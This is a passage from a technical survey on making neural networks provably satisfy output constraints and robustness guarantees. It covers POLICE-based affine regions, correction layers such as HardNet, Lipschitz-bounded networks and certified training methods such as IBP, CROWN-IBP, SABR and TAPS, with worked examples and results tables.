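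In the most informative experiment, a network learned sin(x) with a constraint on each of two intervals. On [π/3, 3π/4] the output had to equal sin(π/3), about 0.87, and on [4π/3, 7π/4] it had to be at most −0.5. The sine already satisfies the inequality, so only the equality conflicted with the data. Ataei and colleagues trained the network without constraints for 1,000 passes, then for up to 200 more with repairs and a growing penalty on violations at the corners. The violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, while the mean squared error outside the two intervals rose 64%, from 0.0044 to 0.0072.

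The method makes the network exactly affine on each interval, but a violation remains because the value on the first interval is controlled by a penalty with a tolerance, which only brings it close to 0.87. An inequality is easier to satisfy in full, since one can train for a slightly stricter limit, such as −0.51, and then check the corners against −0.5.

The other experiments used two-dimensional inputs. In one, a network with 32 hidden neurons separated two spirals while remaining affine on two squares. The loss jumped at the first repair and then fell steadily, though each repair raised the final loss. In another, Ataei and colleagues approximated a non-convex region by placing two squares almost edge to edge. The guarantee covers the squares but not the gap between them, which was ten times the computer's rounding precision.

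The repairs increased training time by 5% to 25% in the spiral task and a similar regression task, and again added no overhead after training. But the time per repair grew rapidly as the networks became wider and deeper, and the timing tests stopped at 64 neurons per layer and eight layers. The tests also used only two regions, whereas robust image classification involves thousands of balls around training images, each of which would need its own activation pattern.

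### Keeping a robot out of a forbidden area

POLICE has so far been used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The rule here usually concerns what happens to the robot that the policy controls, and only indirectly the policy's output. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) consider rules of the form y ≤ d, where y is a weighted sum of the variables that describe the robot's state. They have no equations for the robot's motion, only a simulator for trying out actions.

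A buffer of width r lies in front of the forbidden area and consists of all states with y between d − r and d. A robot that starts outside the forbidden area has to cross the buffer to get in, and it cannot do so if y never increases inside the buffer. POLICE makes the policy affine on the buffer, so a test at the buffer's corners can establish that y never increases there.

The robot's motion is usually not linear, so the test needs a margin. Suppose some linear model predicts the rate of change of y from the state and the action, with an error of at most ε anywhere in the buffer. The test requires y to fall at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner, so the model predicts a fall of at least ε there. Because the policy is affine, the model's prediction is affine in the state, so the predicted fall is at least ε throughout the buffer. The true rate differs from the prediction by at most ε,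 so y does not rise anywhere in the buffer. If the controller acts in discrete time steps, the buffer must also be too wide to cross in a single step.

Training alternates between increasing the policy's reward and penalising it at any corner where it fails the test. On a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, the policy passed the test at every corner and reached the maximum reward after 1,180 episodes. An ordinary policy with the same training and penalties also reached the maximum reward but never met the condition on the whole buffer.

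In a harder task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target just below a forbidden block. Bouvier and colleagues ran each trained policy for 500 episodes. They built their own version on TD3, a standard learning algorithm. CPO treats the rule as a soft constraint, and PPO-Barrier learns a function meant to certify safety.

| Policy | Reached the target without a violation | Episodes without a violation |
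|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% |
| POLICEd RL, no penalty in training | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| TD3 | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| TD3, no penalty in training | 48.8% | 53.4% |

Without the penalty, the POLICEd policy was still affine on its buffer, but it broke the rule in 58.4% of episodes. The affine structure made safety easy to test, and the penalty produced a policy that passed the test.

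Observing no violations in 500 episodes shows only that the true violation rate is probably below about 0.6%. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but it depends on ε, which Bouvier and colleagues estimate from sampled movements of the robot. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails even if the policy is exactly affine. If it is far too high, the test becomes so strict that the policy has trouble learning to pass it. They leave open how to obtain a reliable upper bound on ε when the state has many variables.

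Training is also not guaranteed to find a safe policy, although Bouvier (2024) writes in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"* that this caused no trouble in the experiments. Given a linear model and linear limits on the actions, a linear program can determine in advance whether a safe affine policy exists. Starting with a buffer of size zero and enlarging it as the rewards improved also helped.

Bouvier and colleagues penalised inadmissible actions because the usual ways of limiting a policy's actions do not fit this scheme. A smooth squashing function at the output is not piecewise linear, and clipping values at a limit adds new kinks that may fall inside the buffer. It is also harder here than in POLICE to avoid evaluating every corner, because the test involves the robot's real motion, which the simulator has to supply separately for each corner.

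The theorem covers only quantities the robot can influence immediately. A motor that applies a force changes a pendulum's speed at once but its angle only later, so by the time the pendulum reaches the limit it may be moving too fast to stop. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the buffer to include speed. The highest speed the buffer allows falls linearly to zero as y approaches its limit, and the test at the corners now requires enough braking to keep the speed below that maximum.

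For the pendulum, this means a pole that tilts to 0.1 radians at less than 1 radian per second will not pass 0.2 radians, as long as the cart's position and speed stay within the ranges covered by the buffer, which has 12 corners. In a simulated space shuttle landing, the POLICEd policy touched down softly from the starting states shown, while the ordinary policy crashed.

Bouvier and colleagues would like to see support for several affine regions, so that a robot can obey several rules, and safety during training as well as after it. mPOLICE handles several regions, but Ataei and colleagues left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. Other recent methods restrict the outputs directly, without requiring the network to be affine. *HardNet++* (2026) enforces nonlinear constraints, and *ShardNet* (2026) adds a projection layer that keeps the outputs within a union of polytopes, which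 may change with the input.

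## Can the network's architecture rule out forbidden outputs?

POLICE makes a network linear on a region but leaves the values there to a penalty. Other architectures restrict the values themselves. An ordinary network computes a raw output, and a fixed final layer maps it into a set of allowed outputs, which may depend on the input. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, state the goal formally. If C(x) is the set of outputs allowed for input x, it amounts to this:

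for every weight setting θ and every input x, the output f_θ(x) lies in C(x).

A specification for a region R fits this form. When x is in R, C(x) contains only the outputs that satisfy the condition Q, and elsewhere it contains all outputs. The network's output may then jump at the edge of R. POLICE avoids this jump, and a designer can prevent it here by tightening the limits gradually as x approaches R.

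ConstraintNet, the architecture of Brosowsky and colleagues, turns the raw output into non-negative weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of the allowed polytope's corners. Such an average always lies inside the polytope. In one example, the network predicts the position of the nose in a photograph, and the prediction can't leave a given triangle. But the method needs a list of corners, so, like POLICE, it has trouble with high-dimensional boxes. RAYEN, a method from 2023, treats the raw output as a step from a known interior point and shortens the step if it would leave the allowed set. It also handles curved convex sets, but the set has to be the same for every input.

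### Correcting one linear inequality

Suppose the output y must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a and b may depend on the input. If the raw output z already satisfies the rule, it can stay as it is. Otherwise, the shortest way back runs directly against a, so y = z − ta for some t. Setting a·y = b gives t = (a·z − b)/‖a‖². One formula covers both cases:

y = z − a × ReLU(a·z − b) / ‖a‖².

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2025) gives an example in which the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, the raw output (3, 5) gives a·z = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, and the formula moves it to (4, 4). At x = 2, the formula moves the same raw output to (4.4, 2.2).

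With a single output and the rule f(x) ≤ 1, the formula becomes min(z, 1). In the running example, it would cut the narrow spike at x = 0.501 from 2 to 1 without anyone having to find it. The formula has a gradient almost everywhere, so the layer can be used from the first step of training and the other weights can adapt to it.

### Several inequalities at once

With several inequalities, a correction for one can break another, and finding the nearest allowed point generally means solving an optimisation problem for every input. HardNet avoids this by accepting an allowed point that may not be the nearest. It handles rules of the form

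l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x),

where each row of the matrix A defines one weighted sum of the outputs. The corrected output is

y = z + A⁺[ReLU(l − Az) − ReLU(Az − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying both sides by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, Ay equals Az with each entry clipped to its own limits, so correcting one row does not change the others. The inverse exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can have at most as many rows as there are outputs. This allows up to two inequalities per output. Setting l equal to u for a row turns its two inequalities into an equation.

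Zhao and colleagues show that the correction can fail when the rows are dependent. For example, suppose a single output y must satisfy y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2. If the uncorrected output is z = 3, it exceeds these limits by 2 and 1. The usual generalisation of A⁺ subtracts the average, 1.5, which leaves y = 1.5 and still violates the first constraint. CAffNet handles dependent rows by correcting the output for each relevant subset of the constraints and keeping the nearest result that satisfies all of them. The drawback is that there can be up to 2^m − 1 subsets for m constraints, or 1,023 for ten.

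*SOC-Net* (2026) extends exact correction to second-order-cone constraints, which include limits on a vector's length, such as a cap on total force.

### Does the correction ruin the fit?

A network can obey its constraints and still be useless, as when a network constrained to f(x) ≤ 1 always outputs zero. Min and Azizan address this with a universal approximation theorem. If plain networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, then networks with the HardNet layer can do the same for every function in that class that obeys the constraints. The theorem assumes a closed and bounded set of inputs, a matrix A that varies continuously with x and has linearly independent rows, and at least one allowed output for each input.

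With a single inequality, HardNet moves the raw output to the nearest point that satisfies it. The allowed outputs form a convex set, so this move never takes the output farther from any allowed point. If the target function satisfies the inequality, the corrected output is therefore at least as close to the target as the raw output was. With several inequalities, the correction can increase the error, but only by a bounded factor.

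The measured results mostly fit this picture:

- **Curve fitting.** The networks learned a function on [−2, 2] from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with forbidden zones across the whole interval. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, against 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one with a penalty. The constraints helped because they carried information about places without data.
- **Optimisation.** The networks had to solve problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the most constraints HardNet can take when each inequality is one-sided. It met all of them and reached an average objective of −14.10, close to the −14.28 of a conventional solver (lower is better). It needed 6.7 milliseconds on the test set instead of 1,182.
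- **Steering.** A simulated vehicle had to avoid two obstacles. HardNet's policy had an average cost of 519 and no violations, while the penalised policy cost 480 but broke the safety rule. A standard filter that corrects a fixed controller's actions was also safe but cost 948, so it paid to train with the correction in place.

The theorem shows that a good network exists, but training also has to find it. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, describe why a correction layer can hinder training. Under the rule y ≤ 1, raw outputs of 2 and 3 both become 1. If the right answer is 0.5, a small change to either raw output still leaves the corrected output at 1, so the gradient is zero and training on that example does not lower the raw output.

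One way to keep the gradient from vanishing entirely is to shrink every raw output towards an interior point by an amount that depends on its distance from that point, so that different raw outputs always give different results. For instance, if the upper limit is 1, a raw output of 2 might become 0.9 and 3 might become 0.95. The network can then approach the boundary but never reach it, which is a drawback when the best decision lies exactly on a limit, as it often does in optimisation.

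### Blending with a safe rule

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, combine two networks. A task network aims for accuracy, and a safe network meets every constraint throughout a chosen input region. The output is

y = (1 − α) × task output + α × safe output,

with the smallest α between 0 and 1 that satisfies all the constraints. The slack of a constraint is the distance left before its limit, and it is negative when the output breaks the limit. Because the constraints are linear, the slack of the blend is the same blend of the two slacks. A violated constraint therefore needs

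α = −(task slack) / (safe slack − task slack),

and the largest such value satisfies them all. Under the rule y ≤ 1, a task output of 3 has slack −2 and a safe output of 0 has slack 1. This gives α = 2/3 and y = 1.

The safe network is a linear function of the input, which a solver computes before training. It must satisfy the constraints at infinitely many inputs, but a finite set of numbers can prove that it does. Let the input region be all x with Px ≥ p, and let c·x be the slack of one constraint. If there are non-negative numbers λ with Pᵀλ = c and p·λ ≥ t, then c·x = λ·Px ≥ λ·p ≥ t for every x in the region. A linear program can search for the safe function and these numbers together while maximising the margin t. When the constraints' coefficients also depend on the input, the search becomes a semidefinite program, which is harder but still tractable. The method fails if no linear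 function is safe on the whole region.

Constante Flores and colleagues also prove a universal approximation theorem. Intuitively, if the safe output has a margin of at least t and the task output exceeds a limit by a small amount e, then α, the weight on the safe output, is at most e/(t + e), so the blend stays close to the task output.

They tested the method on electricity grids with 14 to 200 nodes, where the network had to choose the cheapest generation to meet a given demand. The blend never broke a constraint, and its average cost was between 0% and 1.27% above the optimum. The safe function alone also satisfied every constraint, but it cost 9% to 31% more than the optimum. On a portfolio problem, the average gap from the optimum was 2.35% for the blend and 48.56% for the safe function.

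The gain in speed was modest. The network took 2.1 to 2.8 milliseconds per problem, while a commercial solver, running on different hardware, took 0.2 to 5.5. The network was clearly faster only on the two largest grids.

The approximation theorem does not guarantee that training will succeed, as two runs with the same architecture on the 30-node grid show. The gap was 0.00% when the task network first learned to imitate the safe function, but 10.60% when it started from random weights. The safe function alone had a gap of 10.20%, so training from scratch gained nothing. Perhaps the task network started far outside the limits, where α is close to 1 and the output hardly depends on that network.

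### Solving for the last layer

Some rules contain an "or", such as requiring a Beatles song to be classed as rock or pop. The allowed outputs then form a union of separate convex sets, which HardNet's formula and the blend don't cover. DeepSaDe, by Goyal and colleagues, handles such rules by using a constraint solver to choose the last layer's weights.

For each batch of examples, DeepSaDe uses interval bound propagation to compute a box that contains every possible input to the last layer. Extra connections copy the relevant original inputs, such as the artist, directly to that layer so the rule can refer to them. The algorithm then tries a few weight settings along the gradient and accepts the first that satisfies the rule for every point in the box. If none does, a solver searches nearby for weights that satisfy the rule and fit as many examples as possible.

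Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers, which can break the rule again, so DeepSaDe saves candidate networks before this update. Its guarantee therefore covers the saved network rather than every weight setting, and only for inputs within the bounds used in training. Because interval bounds are loose, the solver can enforce a stricter rule than the original.

DeepSaDe's networks satisfied their rules in all five tasks. In a loan task, their accuracy was 80.0%, against 80.2% for the better penalty method. Another task was to read four handwritten digits, with the rule that the predicted digits must sum to more than 10. DeepSaDe got all four right in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary network, which broke the rule 12% of the time. Training on the digits took about 63 hours instead of one.

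Another task was to predict five household expenses. Their total must not exceed income, and spending on going out must be below 5% of income. DeepSaDe took 28 hours to train, compared with four minutes for the penalised network, and its mean squared error was 26% higher. The rules are two independent linear limits on five outputs, so HardNet's formula could enforce them directly if "below 5%" were relaxed to "at most 5%".

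| Method | Rules it accepts | Training cost | Cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet (Min and Azizan) | Independent linear limits, at most two per output | 1.4 to 17 times a plain network | 6 to 21 times a plain network |
| Decision rules (Constante Flores and colleagues) | Any number of linear limits, if a linear safe function exists | One linear or semidefinite program, then ordinary training | 2.1 to 2.8 ms per input |
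| DeepSaDe (Goyal and colleagues) | If-then rules that the solver can handle | 10 to 500 times the baselines | No correction needed |

### Limiting how fast the outputs can change

These methods need to know the allowed outputs in advance. That is awkward for robustness, where the rule is that the predicted class must stay the same in a ball around each input, whatever the class is. An architecture can instead limit how fast the outputs change. A network F is L-Lipschitz if

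‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Distances here use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The spike in the running example rises by 1 over a distance of 0.001, so no network with L = 1 could produce it.

Let M be the margin at x, the highest class score minus the second highest. If the input moves by δ, the vector of scores changes by some d of length at most L‖δ‖. The winner's lead over any other class can shrink by at most √2 × ‖d‖, which happens when the winner's score falls and the other's rises by the same amount. The class therefore can't change while √2 × L‖δ‖ is less than M, which gives the certified radius

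r = M / (√2 × L).

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and top two scores of 2.0 and 1.3, the prediction cannot change within a radius of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and no verifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a prediction guaranteed to be stable may still be wrong.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid L for the network. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU's constant is 1. The product can be far larger than the smallest valid L. In the running example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), each of the two linear layers has a constant of √2, so the product gives L = 2, although the function's slope never exceeds 1.

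Designers can build every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. If the layer uses this exponential as its weight matrix, the limit holds for every value of θ, so training can change θ freely. After training, the engineer can store the resulting matrix, so the layer takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

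Limiting L alone doesn't make the radii useful. Brau and colleagues call a network trained without regard to margins "certifiable but useless", because its certificates are correct but close to zero. The usual remedy is a loss that penalises any margin below √2 × L × ε for a target radius ε. Brau and colleagues also compare an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the bounded one had a certified radius of about 0.24.

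*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following accuracies for its own network and for BRONet, a leading 2025 design. The last three columns give certified accuracy for ℓ2 balls of the stated radius.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
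| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both networks were trained with extra AI-generated images, and LipNeXt was several times larger than BRONet. On Tiny-ImageNet, a LipNeXt slightly smaller than BRONet still did better at every radius.

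These ℓ2 balls are not comparable with the earlier ones, which allow every pixel to change by up to ε. With an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, one colour value in a CIFAR image can change by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values can change by about 0.65 of a step each.

Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter design for two different radii. The version trained for a radius of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The version trained for a radius of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

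Approximation theory explains little of this loss. A 2025 theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb shows that certain ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. According to Brau and colleagues, the case of several outputs, which includes most classifiers, remains open. Even a theorem for several outputs would cover only functions that change slowly, and an accurate classifier may not be one of them.

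The certificate also depends on a correct value of L. A common algorithm for computing the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that figure allows. Algorithms that approach the singular value from above avoid the underestimate.

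## How does certified training put the worst case into the loss?

Certified training keeps an ordinary network, with no correction layer and no built-in limit on its slope, and changes the loss instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the examples. Robust training aims to minimise the average of the worst loss around each example:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [the maximum over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)].

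Here y is the correct class, B(x) is the ball around x, and ℓ is the loss. For a specification on one fixed region, R replaces B(x). The outer minimisation uses ordinary gradient descent, but De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, note that computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network. Training would have to compute it for every example at every step, so all practical methods replace it with something easier to compute.

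### A search gives too low a value

Adversarial training searches the ball for a point with high loss and uses that loss in place of the maximum. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It moves any pixel that leaves the ball back to the edge. Because the final point is in the ball, its loss can't exceed the true maximum, but it may be lower.

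Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example in which a PGD attack misses the worst case. They attacked a picture of a handwritten eight with 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two. Training on the PGD result would have treated this example as safe.

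### A bound gives too high a value

Certified training computes a limit that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball. The margin m_i is the correct class's score minus the score of another class i. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins:

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_i)), summed over the wrong classes.

The loss ℓ falls whenever a margin rises. So if a verifier computes a lower bound b_i on each margin m_i that holds throughout the ball, ℓ(b) is an upper bound on the loss everywhere in the ball.

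Suppose there are three classes and the margins at the original image are 3 and 4, which gives a loss of 0.07. A search of the region finds a point with margins 2 and 1.5, where the loss is 0.31. A bound shows that the margins never drop below 1 and −0.5, so the loss is at most 1.10. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 1.10. Adversarial training lowers the loss found by the search, while certified training lowers the upper bound.

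Gradient descent can work on ℓ(b) because the bound is a formula in the weights. With IBP, a neuron's lower limit before its ReLU is Wc − |W|r plus the bias, where c and r are the centres and half-widths of its input intervals. The derivative of this limit with respect to the weight W_ij is c_j − sign(W_ij) r_j. The second term pushes the weight towards zero, more strongly when the incoming interval is wider. Certified training therefore tends to produce small weights where the intervals are wide, even if large ones would fit the data better.

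### One adjustable weight

The running example shows what this does to a function. Give the second neuron an adjustable weight w:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − w × ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], with the rule f(x) ≥ −0.5.

IBP's lower limit for f is now −w. At w = 1, which gives the original function, this limit is too low to prove the rule, even though the rule is true. A penalty on the bound, max(0, w − 0.5), has a slope of 1 at w = 1, so training reduces w until it reaches 0.5. The lower limit is then −0.5, and IBP can prove the rule.

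But f(1) has moved from 1 to 1.5. The old function already obeyed the rule, so the change only made the function fit the bound, without making it safer. Adversarial training would not have changed w, because the lowest value any search could find at w = 1 is 0.

The bound is also only a penalty, so training balances it against the fit to the data. If the data follow the original function, the mean squared error is (1 − w)²/6. Adding λ times the penalty lowers the best w to 1 − 3λ, but no further than 0.5. With λ = 0.1, training stops at w = 0.7, where the function is distorted and IBP still cannot prove the rule. The proof requires λ of at least 1/6.

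If more weights are free to change, a better solution is the network 1 − ReLU(−x). It computes exactly the original function, and IBP gives its exact range, [0, 1]. Certified training works well when gradient descent finds weights like these, which fit the data and keep the IBP bound tight, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

### IBP training and the gradual increase of the radius

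Gowal and colleagues made IBP practical for training with the loss

κ × ℓ(m at the original image) + (1 − κ) × ℓ(b from IBP).

The second term bounds the worst case, and the first keeps the network accurate on unmodified images. At the start of training the intervals are so wide that the second term is huge, and the quickest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights until the network hardly responds to its input. Gowal and colleagues therefore start the radius ε at 0, where the bound equals the actual margins, and slowly raise it to its target while lowering κ from 1 to 0.5. Their experiments showed that raising ε gradually was necessary.

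They also tightened the bound at the last layer. Suppose the correct class's score is z and another class's is z − 1, with z between 0 and 5. Separate intervals for the two scores allow a margin as low as 0 − 4 = −4, even though the true margin is always 1. Subtracting the two rows of weights before applying interval arithmetic gives exactly 1.

On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with a method based on linear relaxation.

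Training had adapted the networks to the IBP bound. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, a computationally intensive solver verified only 0.16 percentage points more of the test images than IBP alone. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the gap was 5.9 points.

This fit is specific to IBP. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP for a radius of 0.3. IBP failed to verify 10.7% of the test images, while CROWN, usually the tighter method, failed on 65.3%. CROWN can do worse partly because its lower line for an unstable ReLU may fall below zero, even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

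### CROWN-IBP and the trouble with tighter bounds

IBP training is fast but unstable at the start, when the bounds are loosest. Full CROWN is tighter but too slow, because it runs a separate backward calculation for the neurons of every hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in CROWN-IBP. IBP bounds the hidden neurons, and a single backward calculation from the output then bounds the margins. Apart from the IBP pass, this costs about as many ordinary passes as there are classes. The worst-case term of the loss becomes

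ℓ((1 − β) × b from IBP + β × b from CROWN-IBP).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so this term still bounds the worst case. In most of the experiments, β fell from 1 to 0 as the radius grew, so training began with the tighter bound and ended with plain IBP.

In the running example, CROWN's lower limit is 0 for any w from 0 to 2, so the combined limit is −(1 − β)w. When β is 0.5 or more, w = 1 satisfies the rule, so training has no need to change the weight. As β falls from 0.5 to zero, w has to drop from 1 to 0.5 to keep satisfying the rule.

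Networks trained on tighter bounds have often ended up worse than those trained on looser ones. Zhang and colleagues observed that training on linear relaxations alone kept the weights small as the radius grew, and they suspected that this reduced the network's capacity. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes a bound's success or failure in training to its continuity and sensitivity as well as its tightness. Continuity means that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bound, and sensitivity concerns how strongly the bound reacts to the weights.

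CROWN's bound can jump when a parameter changes slightly, as the running example shows. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, CROWN as Zhang and colleagues use it sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is greater than |l|, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the second neuron has a small bias, so that it computes ReLU(x + b), and w stays at 1. If b is just above zero, the slope is 1 and CROWN's upper limit for f is about 1. If b is just below zero, the slope is 0 and the upper limit is 2. The bound doubles although the function barely changes, and the gradient on either side gives no information about the jump. The IBP limit stays close to 2 on both sides.

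### Starting with narrow intervals

Raising the radius slowly takes a lot of computation. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier training runs of 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the data, one of which used 900 passes for this warm-up. The paper traces the need for the warm-up partly to the random initial weights.

Let n be the number of inputs to each neuron in a layer. At the start, a ReLU halves the average width of an interval, and the next layer's weights add the widths up, so from one layer to the next the average width grows by a factor of

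(n/2) × the average of |W|.

With a common choice of starting weights, the factor is √n/4, which is about 45 for the largest layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments (n = 32,768). They instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the average of |W| equal to 2/n and the factor exactly 1.

IBP training also tends to turn neurons off, because a neuron that is off throughout the ball outputs exactly zero and its interval has no width. A network with too many of these dead neurons has little capacity left. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation, which re-centres each layer's values, and with two penalties during the warm-up. One penalty keeps the intervals from widening with depth, and the other balances the influence of the neurons that are on and off. Both fade out as the radius reaches its target, leaving only the IBP loss.

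With these changes, 160 passes were enough on CIFAR-10. The new starting weights did not help reliably on their own, but they did when combined with the penalties.

### SABR: a small box in a bad place

IBP's error grows with the size of the box, and faster than in proportion. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear layers multiply the width of a box by 10 to 100. Their method, SABR, therefore propagates only a small part of the ball. A PGD search finds a bad point, and SABR places a box of radius λε around it, shifted if necessary so that it stays inside the ball. The loss is

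ℓ(b from IBP on the small box).

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

With λ = 0.2 in the running example, the lowest point at w = 1 is x = −1, so the small box is [−1, −0.6]. IBP gives a range of [0, 0.4] there, so the penalty is zero and w can stay at 1. The function keeps its shape, but IBP still cannot prove the rule on the full region, so proving it requires a better verifier such as CROWN.

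Müller and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10. As they reduced λ, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share that a branch-and-bound verifier could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when λ became too small. In one comparison, they measured how closely the gradients of the robust and ordinary losses aligned, where 1 means the same direction. The

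 alignment was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP, so SABR's loss conflicted less with accuracy.

SABR's penalty is not sound, because it can miss violations outside the small box. Subtracting twice the narrow spike at x = 0.501 from the function makes it drop to −1 there, which breaks the rule. A search that ends at x = −1 misses the spike, and the small box doesn't contain it, so SABR's penalty is still zero. IBP on the full region gives a lower limit of about −2,000, which is extremely loose but does not miss the violation.

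Kaulen and colleagues describe a variant of SABR, used on some benchmarks, that multiplies the interval limits by a constant below 1 before each ReLU. The result is not guaranteed to be a valid bound, even for the small box.

### TAPS: intervals first, then a search

TAPS, from Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, divides the network by depth instead. IBP carries the whole ball through the early layers and produces a box of possible hidden values. PGD then searches that box for the values that do worst in the remaining layers, with a separate search for each wrong class. If t_i is the lowest margin that the search finds for class i, the loss is

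ℓ(t) × ℓ(b from IBP).

The box makes t too low because it contains hidden values that no real input produces, and the search may make t too high by missing the worst point in the box. These errors partly cancel, but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger for a given image.

TAPS doesn't improve on IBP in the running example. Only a linear layer follows the ReLUs, so the search finds the worst corner of the box exactly and returns the IBP limit of −w. TAPS helps when several layers remain after the split, because IBP's errors would otherwise multiply across them.

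Training the early layers requires knowing how the point found by the search would move if the sides of the box moved. The search does not supply this derivative, so Mao and colleagues define a substitute. If a coordinate of the point lies on one side of the box, it moves fully with that side. The side's influence falls linearly to zero at the middle of the box.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted average

De Palma and colleagues asked whether such careful constructions are needed. Their simplest loss, MTL-IBP, just averages the two extremes:

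(1 − α) × ℓ(m at the point found by the search) + α × ℓ(b from IBP).

In the three-class example, with losses of 0.31 and 1.10, α = 0.05 gives a loss of 0.35 and α = 0.5 gives 0.71. If the true worst-case loss is 0.5, the first is too low and the second is too high. A related version, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss instead of averaging the losses.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* calls a family of losses expressive if one setting moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the certified loss. SABR is one such family. The paper argues that this adjustability matters more than the exact formula, and its experiments support this, since simple averages matched or beat more elaborate methods. The setting that best approximated the true worst-case loss did not always produce the best network. So besides helping to estimate the maximum,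 the IBP term acts as a regulariser that keeps the network simple enough for a verifier to handle later.

A small α corresponds to a small λ in the running example. With λ = 0.05, w settles at 0.85 and f(1) rises only to 1.15. IBP's lower limit is then −0.85, which is too low to prove the rule, but CROWN's is still 0, which is high enough.

### Set-based training: shrinking the set of outputs

A box bounds each neuron separately, so it loses the information that neurons depend on the same input. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) uses zonotopes, which keep part of this information. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a factor vary together. The method propagates a zonotope through the network to get a set that encloses every possible output, then assigns a separate gradient to each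 output in the set. These gradients point towards the centre of the set, so a training step shrinks the set.

In the running example, write x as a factor p. A standard enclosure of the ReLU adds a new factor q and replaces ReLU(x) with 0.25 + 0.5p + 0.25q. The output is then

(1 − 0.25w) + (1 − 0.5w)p − 0.25wq.

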